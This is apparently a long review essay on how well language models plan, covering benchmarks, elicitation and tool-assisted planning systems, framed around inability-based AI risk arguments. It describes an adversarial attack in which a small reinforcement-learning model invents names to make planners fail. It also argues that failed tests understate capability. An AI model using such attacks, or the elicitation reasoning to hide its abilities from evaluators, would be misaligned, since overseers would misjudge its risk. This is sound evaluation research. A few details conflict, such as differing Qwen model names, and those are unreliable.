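GPT-5.6 Sol produced an estimate and a valid proof for all 13 domains in the study. With these estimates, the search solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. In three domains that the researchers had kept private until the experiments, the search solved 67 of 270 tasks and Scorpion solved 51. These results aren't comparable with the scores from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the model wrote no plans itself and only the shortest plans counted. The private domains are relevant to whether the model relies on recall, because GPT-5.6 Sol cannot have read about them and still proved a lower bound on the number of actions any solution needs.

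## Planning weaknesses that later models still show

The best language models now solve about as many competition tasks as the best planners, but researchers keep finding related tasks that models do badly on. Some of these findings come from models that were already old when the research was published. Determining what today's models can't do therefore requires checking which models showed each weakness and when they were released.

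### Names chosen to make a model fail

Replacing names with random strings no longer hurts the best models' performance much. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (November 2026), Stephen Obadinma and Xiaodan Zhu of Queen's University in Canada looked for names that would hurt it more.

The attacker, Symbolic-Swapper, is a small language model (Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters) that generates new names for everything in a domain. During the attacker's training, the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2 tries to plan with those names. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker when the plan fails, with a bonus for names that are far in meaning from the originals. Another language model analyzes the failed reasoning and suggests kinds of names to try next. A solver confirms that each renamed task still has a valid plan.

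Obadinma and Zhu then tried the names on two other reasoning models, o4-mini (April 2025) and R1-0528 (May 2025), an update of DeepSeek's R1. In Unlock, a character on a grid has to fetch a key and open a door. In Go to Object, it only has to reach a particular object. These are the success rates with one attempt per task:

| Task | Model | Original names | Random words | Symbolic-Swapper's names |
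|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock | R1-0528 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlock | o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Go to Object | R1-0528 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Go to Object | o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Blocksworld | R1-0528 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Blocksworld | o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |

The drop of over 70% in the paper's summary fits Unlock, where both models lost about 83% of their original success, but not R1-0528's loss of 63% on Blocksworld. For o4-mini on Blocksworld, the attacker's names reduced success barely more than random words did.

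Two further experiments suggest that the weakness is fairly shallow. When a checker identified the errors in R1-0528's plan and let it try again, for up to three rounds, it solved 76% of the Blocksworld tasks under attack instead of 33%. On Unlock, the same help only raised its score from 14% to 27%. Obadinma and Zhu also asked R1-0528 to guess the ordinary meaning of each new name. It guessed most of them correctly, even in name sets where its planning had failed, and in Go to Object it then planned well with its own translation. Unlike GPT-4, R1-0528 could make good use of a translation, but it didn't produce one unless asked.

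The attack also worked on two open models, gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) and Qwen3-Next-80B (September 2025). Nobody seems to have published a test of it on a frontier model from 2026.

### Goals that no plan can reach

Some planning tasks have no valid plan, such as a Blocksworld task whose goal is to have A on B, B on C and C on A. A classical planner can prove that such a task is unsolvable by checking every reachable state. A language model has to notice that no plan exists and report it.

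Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 unsolvable Blocksworld tasks in September 2024. It identified 27 as unsolvable and returned an empty plan without explanation for another 19. Earlier models had generally identified none. o1-preview also labelled 11.5% of solvable tasks impossible when the names in them were random strings.

No later reasoning model seems to have a published score on this test. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, October 2026) deliberately used ordinary models rather than reasoning models. They came from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, which date from 2024 and early 2025. These models recognised unsolvable tasks in 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9%. Among models that only had to write a plan, more than half of the successes came from a single task, in which a robot had no way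 of picking up a ball. The models wrongly gave up only once in 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks. They seem to have had a strong tendency to produce a plan whatever the task.

The same study found that these models did worse when they acted step by step. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks by writing out a whole plan. The best agent, which took one action at a time and failed if it tried a forbidden one, solved 40%. This is odd because an agent could look up the full task with four requests, write the whole plan and then carry it out, so acting can't be harder here. Agents could also ask to see the current state before every action, but they did so before only 7% of their actions.

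There are newer figures for other kinds of impossible task. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, took tasks in which a model plans a series of tool calls and made them unsolvable in four ways. The figures show how often each model refused, as it should have:

| Model | Released | Contradictory requirements | Missing information | Missing tool | Image not accessible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
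| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 78% | 39% | 30% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |

Better planning apparently doesn't come with better recognition of unsolvable tasks. Gemini 3 Pro wrote correct full plans for 71% of the solvable tasks, while GPT-4o did so for fewer than 20%. But GPT-4o refused slightly more of the unsolvable tasks, on average 53% compared with Gemini's 47%.

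Later models do better on puzzles. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included mazes with an obstacle at a junction that every route has to pass, which is close to a simple planning task. Three models released in late 2025 recognised most of the harder blocked mazes as unsolvable: Gemini 3 recognised 91%, GPT-5.1 94% and DeepSeek-V3.2 98%. They did far worse on competition mathematics problems with a hidden contradiction, each recognising fewer than half.

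Peng and colleagues also trained a very small model, Qwen3-4B, on 637 problems, a little under half of them unsolvable. Its recognition rate rose from 38.8% to 87.5%, slightly above all three large models, and it also got better at the solvable problems. Most test puzzles were of the same kinds as the training puzzles, so the improvement may be narrow. Still, since a few hundred examples can largely remove the failure, it looks more like a habit than a limit on what language models can do.

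### Short questions about actions and states

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2026) splits planning into eight kinds of short question. One kind asks for every action that is possible now. In the earlier example of three blocks, with C on A, and A and B on the table, the only possible actions are unstacking C from A and picking up B. A model that lists only one gets no credit. Another kind asks what the state will be after a given action. A third asks for a landmark, a fact that must become true at some point in every valid plan (here, that nothing is on A). Perhaps the hardest kind asks for an action that can never become possible, such as unloading a truck in a town that no road reaches.

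With a few exceptions, every model scored below 65%. Kokel and colleagues concluded that the models lacked even the basic ability to identify the possible actions. The paper appeared at a 2026 conference, but the reasoning models it covers include o1-preview, from September 2024. That model was one of the exceptions, correctly answering 89% of the questions about the state after an action and 80% of those about a good next action.

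Models can score low on these questions and still write good plans, particularly in domains with a simple general method. A solver needs only one useful action at each step, not a complete list, and may never have to work out what can't happen.

In July 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, asked whether a single ability could explain the pattern of scores. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

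*P* = σ(θ − *b*),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If a question draws on two separate abilities, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other, the chance is

*P* = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂).

If a model has a 90% chance of getting one part of a question right and a 10% chance of getting the other part right, its chance of a correct answer is only 9%. The two-ability version fitted the data better, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, but the practical difference was small. The two-ability version predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, against 84.7% for the one-ability version.

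Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities. Operational reasoning covers what an action does and whether it is possible, while structural enumeration covers what can and can't happen anywhere in the space of states. Operational reasoning improved with larger models and longer intermediate text, but structural enumeration hardly changed. If that holds for frontier models, rising planning scores could hide a lack of progress in structural enumeration.

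To find out what Qwen3.5-27B was missing, Huang and colleagues gave it a complete list of what was reachable. Its score on questions about reachable facts rose from 56.9% to 70.0%, but fell to 35.4% when it had to write a program to produce the list itself. They concluded that the model could read such a list but not produce one.

The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. The list barely changed the score on landmark questions (53.8% without it, 52.3% with it) and raised the score on impossible actions only from 6.9% to 10.0%. The programs also failed mostly because the model described the task wrongly in code. Its program was right for 325 of the 1,040 questions, and it answered all 325 correctly. A model that programs better should therefore do much better with the same method. Current frontier models program far better than Qwen3.5-27B, as GPT-5.6 Sol's planning estimates and proofs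 suggest.

Huang and colleagues tested only open models with up to 27 billion parameters, not GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. They acknowledge that larger models might have different structural abilities.

### Shortest plans

Unlike a language model, an optimal planner guarantees the shortest plan if it finishes. But optimal planners often don't finish, and it's no longer clear that they outperform language models in practice.

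The Google DeepMind paper *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* tested Gemini 3 Pro on large Blocksworld tasks. In most of them, each tower contained at most one block that the goal required. The solver has to dig out each required block and then stack them all into one new tower. Each block in the way costs two actions, and so does each required block after the one at the bottom. The length of the shortest plan is therefore

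2*D* + 2(*n* − 1),

where *D* is the total number of blocks in the way and *n* the number of required blocks. With three required blocks and ten blocks in the way, it is 24 actions.

Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 required blocks. The optimal planner, A* with a standard estimate called LM-Cut, solved none of the tasks within its 60-second limit. That limit was short, since Corrêa and colleagues gave the planner LAMA 30 minutes in their competition tests. The tasks also suited the model, because the towers don't interfere with one another and a simple rule gives the shortest plan without search.

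The rule fails when two required blocks sit in the same tower. On such tasks, Gemini 3 Pro still wrote a valid plan about 58% of the time, but a shortest plan only 10% of the time. Its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Even when the towers were independent, it wrote a valid plan for about 58% of the tasks and a shortest plan for only 21% of them. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the model as finding a shortest plan whenever it succeeds.

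A model from November 2025 still has a real weakness in planning tasks whose parts interfere with each other. This weakness matters a good deal for running a warehouse but less for judging risk, because a plan that is a third longer than necessary still reaches its goal.

### Consistency

A model that can solve a task may still sometimes fail at it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google study, tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and given four tries they succeeded on every family. When every try in a family had to succeed, their average fell to 85.8%, with individual models ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

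Independent errors alone would explain much of this fall. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets four questions in a row right 0.97⁴ ≈ 88.5% of the time. The questions are also unusually likely to cause errors, because Kelly and colleagues started only from ones that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Those five included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so this is the most up-to-date evidence of any weakness considered so far.

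However, it is not evidence about planning, because the questions cover arithmetic, counting, common sense and following instructions, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Where a plan validator exists, someone can also rerun the model until a plan passes, so an occasional failure only causes a delay. Consistency therefore matters less there than in settings where the first mistake is final.

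Selection also affects a benchmark that does test planning. In *PlanningBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated realistic scheduling, staffing and routing problems with many interacting requirements, and report that even the strongest models they tested solved a limited share. But their generator includes a model that tries the problems, and it makes a problem harder whenever that model solves it completely. Some of the difficulty is therefore deliberate, so the scores are a poor guide to how well models would plan the schedules and routes people need.

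### Cost compared with planners

Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, object that asking a language model directly for plans gives no guarantees and often uses substantial resources. They describe a shift towards having the model write a solver for a whole family of tasks. The resource-intensive model then runs once, and the solver, an ordinary program, produces the plans.

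A classical planner is much cheaper than a language model on tasks it can solve quickly, but the gap need not widen on harder tasks, because the planner's search can grow exponentially with the size of the task. In the Google DeepMind tests, Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 47 tokens of intermediate text for each action in the shortest plan, however long the plan was, so its costs grew in proportion to the plan's length until it began to fail. At that rate, a plan of 500 actions would take 23,500 tokens, which would cost about 24 cents at $10 per million tokens, the list price of GPT-4o's output in January 2026.

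### Limits that follow from a proof

None of these failures follows from a theorem. The best-known theorem about planning applies to every solver, including people and classical planners. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a planning task has a valid plan is PSPACE-complete, for actions with preconditions and effects like those in Blocksworld. This means that a program can decide the question using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the task, and that the question is at least as hard as any other that a program can decide within such memory. Most computer scientists believe that no method can do this quickly for every task, though nobody has proved it. Part of the difficulty is that plans can be very long: twenty true-or-false facts allow 2²⁰ states, so a shortest plan may need as many as 1,048,575 actions. The theorem concerns the hardest tasks that the notation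 can express. Many ordinary tasks are far easier, including finding a valid plan in Blocksworld when it need not be the shortest.

Newer theory also deals with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) proved that a transformer trained only on short plans can learn to check much longer ones. The proof assumes an idealised model of training and covers a large class of domains. A sufficient condition for the result is that every effect listed for an action changes something whenever the action happens.

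Blocksworld meets this condition, so a transformer can check a plan by counting. To track whether block A is on the table, it starts at one if A was there at the beginning and at zero otherwise. It then adds one each time the hand puts A down and subtracts one each time the hand picks A up. The result is one if A is on the table and zero if it isn't.

Counting actions isn't enough to check a plan when an action may change nothing. Suppose one action puts a red ball in a bag, even if the bag already has one, and another removes all the red balls. To tell whether the bag contains a red ball, the checker has to find which action came last, not how many times each occurred. Sarrof and colleagues proved that checking plans in some domains of this kind lies outside C-RASP, a formal language for computations that transformers can learn to extend to longer inputs. In earlier experiments, transformers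 tended to fail on longer inputs when the task lay outside C-RASP. The theory therefore predicts, but doesn't prove, that they will fail on longer inputs in these domains too.

Both results concern checking a plan rather than finding one, and both treat checking as a single verdict on the whole plan. A reasoning model can instead write down the state after each action, so it needs only the latest state to judge the next action. The negative result therefore doesn't prove that reasoning models can't check such plans, let alone that they can't make them.

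### Current models, older models and proofs

By early December 2026, the published evidence for each weakness stood as follows:

| Weakness | Newest models tested | Released | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent answers to simple questions | 18 frontier and smaller models | Up to 2026 | Shown on current models |
| Names chosen to cause failure | gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B | August–September 2025 | Shown only on older models |
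| Unsolvable Blocksworld tasks | o1-preview (reasoning), Gemini 2.0 (ordinary) | September 2024 to early 2025 | Shown only on older models |
| Unsolvable tool-use tasks | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Shown only on older models |
| Short questions about actions and states | Qwen3.8-27B | 2026 | Shown only on older or small models |
| Shortest plans when goals interfere | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Shown only on older models |
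| Higher cost than a planner on easy tasks | GPT-5 | August 2025 | Measured only on older models |
| No known fast method for every planning task | Not applicable | Not applicable | Hardness proved for all solvers, including planners |

Models like Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may still have any of the weaknesses grouped under "Older", but nobody seems to have published tests that would show whether they do. This table contains no planning failure that is both specific to language models and documented in current frontier models.

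## What a failed planning test shows about ability

If a current model failed the missing tests, the argument for low risk would depend on its Bound premise, that the failure shows what the model, or a system built on it, cannot do. A low score alone doesn't establish this, because the score also depends on how the testers used the model.

Write *s*(*M*, *E*, *T*) for the share of the tasks in a set *T* that a model *M* solves under elicitation *E*. Elicitation covers the prompts, computing budget, tools and further training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. For a judgment about risk, the relevant quantity is the best score that anyone could realistically get:

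*A*(*M*, *T*) = the maximum of *s*(*M*, *E*, *T*) over all practicable *E*.

Any single score is a lower bound on *A*. If a model solves 60% of the tasks with some prompt, and a validator accepts the plans, then it can solve at least 60% of them under those conditions, and no later failure changes that. If it solves 5%, we learn only that *A* is at least 5%. A safety case that rests on inability has to treat the 5% as an upper bound, so it must also give a reason to believe that the elicitation was close to the best available.

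With people, failing a planning test seems clearly different from lacking the ability to plan. For *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), the Arizona State group gave 50 people one Blocksworld task each, from the same 600 it used for language models. Eleven of the 50 failed to produce a valid plan. A second attempt or a pencil would probably have been enough for them to succeed, so their failures don't show that they can't restack five blocks.

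Valmeekam and colleagues write that results on a fixed test set "can only serve as an upper bound on performance". Their remark concerns *T*, not *E*, so both it and the opposite reading can be right about the same score. The 600 tasks are small and have been public for years, so a model will probably do worse on larger or newer ones. GPT-4's 35% on plain Blocksworld probably overstates how well it would do with ten blocks, but it certainly understates what people could get from it with five.

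### No successes in 600 tries

GPT-4o solved none of the 600 Mystery Blocksworld tasks when the prompt contained no solved example. If *p* is its true success rate on such tasks, the chance of 600 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/600) ≈ 0.5%.

This is the 95% upper bound. (Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives nearly the same answer.)

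The bound accounts for luck in the choice of tasks, but not for a change of prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also solved none of the 600 tasks, so the same 0.5% bound applies to it. With one solved example in the prompt, it solved 19, or 3.2%, more than six times the bound. Llama 3 70B went from none to 15, and GPT-4o from none to 5. These scores are still very low, but one example took all three models past the 95% confidence bound. Changing the training can matter far more, as o1-preview's score of 317 suggests if OpenAI did build it from GPT-4o.

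A very low success rate can also be enough for someone who can try many times. If each attempt at a task has a 0.5% chance of success, 600 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one valid plan, which a validator will identify. This assumes that the attempts are independent and the tasks equally hard, but a model that averages 0.5% is more likely to solve a few tasks fairly often and the rest never.

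### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known dispute over how to interpret such failures began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). Six Apple researchers tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase gradually. One was Tower of Hanoi, the disc-moving puzzle that Marcus cited as a reason to doubt language models.

In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only the top disk on a peg may move, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and an actor may be with another actor's agent only if the first actor's own agent is also there. Blocks World is a version of Blocksworld with a limited number of stacks.

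| Puzzle | Length of a shortest solution | Where accuracy fell to about zero |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, *N* disks | 2ᴺ − 1 moves | From about 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping, *N* of each colour | (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves | From about 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing, *N* pairs | 11 moves for 3 pairs | Mostly from 3 pairs |
| Blocks World, *N* blocks | Grows roughly in line with *N* | By 30 blocks for DeepSeek R1 |

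The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and R1 were also tested in versions that did not write the long intermediate text. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

Shojaee and colleagues reported two further results that seemed to reflect more than careless errors. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less intermediate text, although they had room to write much more. And when the prompt included a complete algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. They suggested that current approaches might be encountering "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

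### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. (Alex Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) One objection was that the models could not write out the longer solutions. Each move takes about ten tokens, so a solution for *N* disks needs about 10 × (2ᴺ − 1) tokens. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000, which is over the models' limit, so failure at thirteen disks or more shows nothing about reasoning.

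This objection is correct, but it doesn't apply to the main finding. A solution for eight disks needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that most models collapsed well before the limit, and suggested that they were cutting their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. But stopping early is different from making a forbidden move. Shojaee and colleagues replied in the revised version of their paper that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. They also dropped all puzzles with more than twelve disks.

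Errors accumulating at a constant rate don't explain the collapse either. A model with a one-in-40 chance of error on every move would complete the 31 moves for five disks only about 46% of the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost perfectly. Its error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle.

Lawsen's objection about River Crossing was more damaging. When the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues included these unsolvable puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. They have since removed the puzzles, arguing that most models had already failed at three pairs.

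Shojaee and colleagues' reply to a different criticism, about randomness, may contain the most telling result for the Bound premise. A model normally picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. To check whether random errors caused the collapse, they set R1's temperature to zero. R1 then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine on Tower of Hanoi, and at four blocks instead of thirty on Blocks World. They reasonably concluded that randomness hadn't caused the collapse, since R1 did better with it. But a tester who happened to use temperature zero would have reported a limit of about four blocks for a model that still had some success with larger puzzles.

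### Eight disks

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues at the Spanish National Research Council repeated two of the puzzles with some of these faults removed. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials for each puzzle size.

These River Crossing tests used only puzzles that have a solution, and the model solved some with as many as 100 pairs. Those large puzzles can be solved by a simple method because the boat holds four. Two pairs cross together and one pair brings the boat back, repeatedly, so nobody ever leaves their own agent, and 100 pairs take 197 crossings. The hardest puzzles were much smaller, with four or five pairs and a boat for three, and have few solutions. The model also had little trouble with boats for two, which can take at most three pairs across. The models Apple tested had mostly failed at three pairs with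 such a boat, so that failure wasn't common to all reasoning models of the time.

To test whether long answers were the problem in Tower of Hanoi, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked the model for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they ran into difficulty with as few as four disks, mostly because they made legal moves back and forth without making progress.

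Part of Apple's finding held up. Several reasoning models from the first half of 2025 could not reliably write out the moves for the Tower of Hanoi with eight or more disks, and shorter answers did not fix this. The results for more than twelve disks, and for river crossings with more than five pairs and a three-person boat, provided no evidence about reasoning. The suggestion of a fundamental barrier never had much support because it rested on a handful of models and a few ways of using them.

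Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to solve the fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi by writing a function in Lua, a programming language, that prints the solution. He reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although the solution takes 32,767 moves. He ran too few trials to give a precise figure, but there is little reason to doubt the result, because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

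Shojaee and colleagues answered that this was why they had excluded tools. They argued that the models had probably seen the program in training, so writing it doesn't show whether they can reason through the puzzle. They compared it to a student wanting to use software in an exam on integration. This is a good answer if the question is what the model understands. But the Bound premise is about what someone can get done with the model, and for that purpose remembered code works as well as reasoning through the puzzle.

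By the autumn of 2025, researchers had asked for the whole solution at once, asked for it in stages, put the algorithm in the prompt, turned off the randomness and paired two models. These attempts all failed at around eight or nine disks, or earlier. They all required the model to write out every move itself, and a one-line request for a program got past the apparent ceiling. Agreement between failed methods is much better evidence of a ceiling when the methods don't share a restriction that a user could drop.

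### The model and the system around it

Later research found the same gap between working alone and working with code. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested models on a logic puzzle that requires long chains of exact steps, though it is not a planning task. A hidden formula combines many terms by exclusive-or, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The model receives the terms found so far and some data, and has to find the next term. It must first work out what the known terms contribute to each data point and cancel that out, so the work grows with the number of known terms. As that number rose, success at finding the next term collapsed for both small and frontier models, unless they could write and run code.

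The Bound premise covers systems as well as models, and people have found at least three ways to build a system that plans much better than the language model inside it.

#### Translating the task for a planner

In *LLM+P* (2023), the language model only translates, and a classical planner does the planning. A person first writes the PDDL domain file. The language model receives this file, an English description of a task and an example translation, then writes the task file. The planner uses both files to search for a plan.

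On Blocksworld, this system solved 90% of the tasks, while the language model solved 15% to 20% when it planned alone. Without the example translation, the system solved none. Someone who had tested only that version would have concluded that the approach didn't work.

The weak point is the translation. *DUPLEX* (2026) notes that in complex settings language models often write PDDL that is invalid or that means something different from what the user said. Wrong files are worse than invalid ones, because the planner will find a valid plan for the wrong goal and a validator using the same files will accept it. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) measured how often models translate correctly, using goals that video game testers had written in informal English. Every model translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the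 best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%, or about one error in 25 goals. Some errors came from ambiguous wording, which would mislead a human translator too.

These models only had to translate the goal, and LLM+P relied on a person for the domain file. La Malfa and colleagues built a system that runs without human intervention at any stage. Language models write both files from a description in ordinary English and revise them to remove ambiguities and contradictions. An external planner then finds a plan, and a language model translates it into English.

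#### Rejecting bad plans with a checker

In LLM-Modulo, the approach that Kambhampati's group favours, the language model proposes a plan and the validator VAL checks it by replaying the actions. If an action isn't allowed, VAL identifies the action and the precondition that doesn't hold. If every action is allowed but the plan doesn't reach the goal, VAL lists the goal conditions that aren't met. A program turns this feedback into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

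For *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, the group tried this with GPT-4 on 50 tasks from each of three domains, with up to 15 rounds of feedback:

| Domain | Solved with the checker | Average rounds when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 41 of 50 (82%) | 3.68 |
| Logistics | 35 of 50 (70%) | 3.31 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 5 of 50 (10%) | 7.0 |

The 82% is more impressive than it looks, because GPT-4 had already failed all 50 tasks. GPT-4 solves about 34% of Blocksworld tasks on the first attempt when the prompt includes a solved example. If the loop then solves 82% of the rest, the total is 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.82, or about 88%.

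Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, ran GPT-4 on 100 newly generated Blocksworld tasks. It solved 40 alone and 88 when VAL, a plan validator, checked its plans. When a second copy of GPT-4 did the checking instead, the system solved only 55, because the copy accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans it judged. The checker therefore must never accept an invalid plan, but it doesn't have to be very informative. When VAL reported only whether each plan was valid, GPT-4 still solved 74% of the tasks, compared with 86% when it also learned about the first error. Much of the gain therefore comes from retrying until VAL accepts a plan.

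This also explains why the loop did so little for Mystery Blocksworld. A checker can only pick out good plans that the model produces. If attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard, a success rate of 10% within 15 rounds would correspond to about 0.7% per attempt. Models that generate better plans benefit more from a checker. For example, o1-preview mostly failed the larger Blocksworld tasks alone but solved nearly all of them with a checker.

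Checkers can also work without PDDL. Kambhampati and colleagues applied the method to travel planning, with separate small programs to check things like the budget and the variety of attractions. With light human supervision, the language model listed most of the kinds of check that the task needed. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), a similar loop raised GPT-4o's success rate on one set of scheduling problems from 3.43% to 40%.

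#### Writing a program that plans

A language model can also write a program that solves every task in a domain. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) gave models a domain file and two example tasks and asked for a Python program that was either a policy or a heuristic. A policy picks the next action from the current state. A heuristic estimates how far the state is from the goal, which helps a search program choose which states to explore first. The models wrote ten programs of each kind for every domain, and the researchers kept the ones that did best on ten small training tasks.

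If a policy picks a forbidden action, the surrounding code replaces it with a random allowed one. Every action taken is therefore allowed, and any run that reaches the goal is a valid plan, though some runs never reach it.

Chen and colleagues tested the programs on 900 tasks in ten competition domains. The policies alone solved 563, while the classical planner LAMA solved 557 with the same time and memory limits. The heuristics alone solved 397. The researchers solved 630 when they used training results to choose, for each domain, either the policy or a search guided by both programs. On Blocksworld, the policy solved all 90 tasks and LAMA solved 61.

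The policies solved every task in six domains and none in Floortile or Sokoban. Some of their plans were also very poor. A few in the Transport domain had up to 100 times the plan cost of LAMA's, because the policy kept taking random steps and undoing them.

*GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) addresses poor plan quality by repeatedly selecting and revising planning programs. GPT-4o writes several programs for a domain, and a validator checks their plans on training tasks. The programs with the shortest plans are the most likely to go back into the prompt, along with any error messages, and GPT-4o writes new programs from them. The method discards the worst programs. Over eight domains, the final programs scored 0.91 for plan quality, compared with 0.93 for leading planners and 0.64 for programs from simpler prompting. Each final program cost an average of $1.82 to produce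 and took about half a second per task.

GPT-4o solved 0 of 600 Mystery tasks and about a third of the plain ones. The 95% upper bound of 0.5% on its Mystery success rate was correct for one prompt and one set of tasks, but nobody could have inferred from it that the same model could write planning programs almost as good as the best that specialists had built.

All of these systems depend on a correct description of the actions or a reliable checker. Either is easy to write for stacking blocks, but nobody has an equivalent for persuading a bank employee to approve a transfer, so a model's unaided planning may matter more there.

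### When extra machinery doesn't help

More elaborate prompting or agent designs don't always improve a model's planning. The most careful evidence comes from an October 2026 study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, which compared writing a whole plan with acting step by step. They tested their four ordinary models with six prompting strategies and three agent designs, on 40 solvable tasks and 10 unsolvable ones. No strategy or design produced a statistically significant improvement over the simplest version.

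Some of the gains were still large. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step before planning raised its success on the solvable tasks from 57.5% to 77.5%. It solved nine tasks that it had failed with the direct prompt and failed one that it had solved. If the prompt made no difference, each of these ten changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. But the study made 20 such comparisons, and even if no prompt made a difference, about one in 20 would fall below 5% by luck. The researchers' correction therefore requires the strongest result to fall below 5% divided by 20, or 0.25%.

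With 40 tasks, reaching statistical significance takes at least ten changed results, all in the same direction, or a gain of 25 percentage points. A gain of 20 points, even if real, could not have reached significance. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge this and say the gains may be genuine. The study is good evidence against very large improvements from these strategies but weak evidence against moderate ones.

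The drops in performance are harder to dismiss. Tree of Thoughts, a strategy in which the model proposes several partial plans and scores them, used about 22 times as many tokens as the direct prompt and lowered success for three of the four models. All four models also did worse as agents than when they wrote out a whole plan, and the best result fell from 78% to 40%. About two thirds of the agents' runs on solvable tasks ended because the agent tried a forbidden action. In one design, a second call to the same model reviewed each action first, but this hardly changed the number of forbidden actions, and 15% of the runs used up their budget on rejected proposals.

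That reviewer's failure fits the earlier result that GPT-4 accepted most of its own invalid plans. None of the nine strategies and designs included a classical planner, a sound checker or a program that the model had written, so the study isn't evidence against those methods. It suggests that calling an ordinary model more times adds little. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend using a sound validator to block the agent's forbidden actions, but they leave open whether the agent would then recover.

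In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 solve Tower of Hanoi one move at a time. The software blocked forbidden moves and reported the new position after each move. Both models failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once, often because they returned to earlier positions and repeated the same moves. Su and colleagues ran each test only once and used only one type of puzzle, so the exact sizes at which the models failed mean little, but the looping resembles what the Spanish researchers saw with two copies of Gemini.

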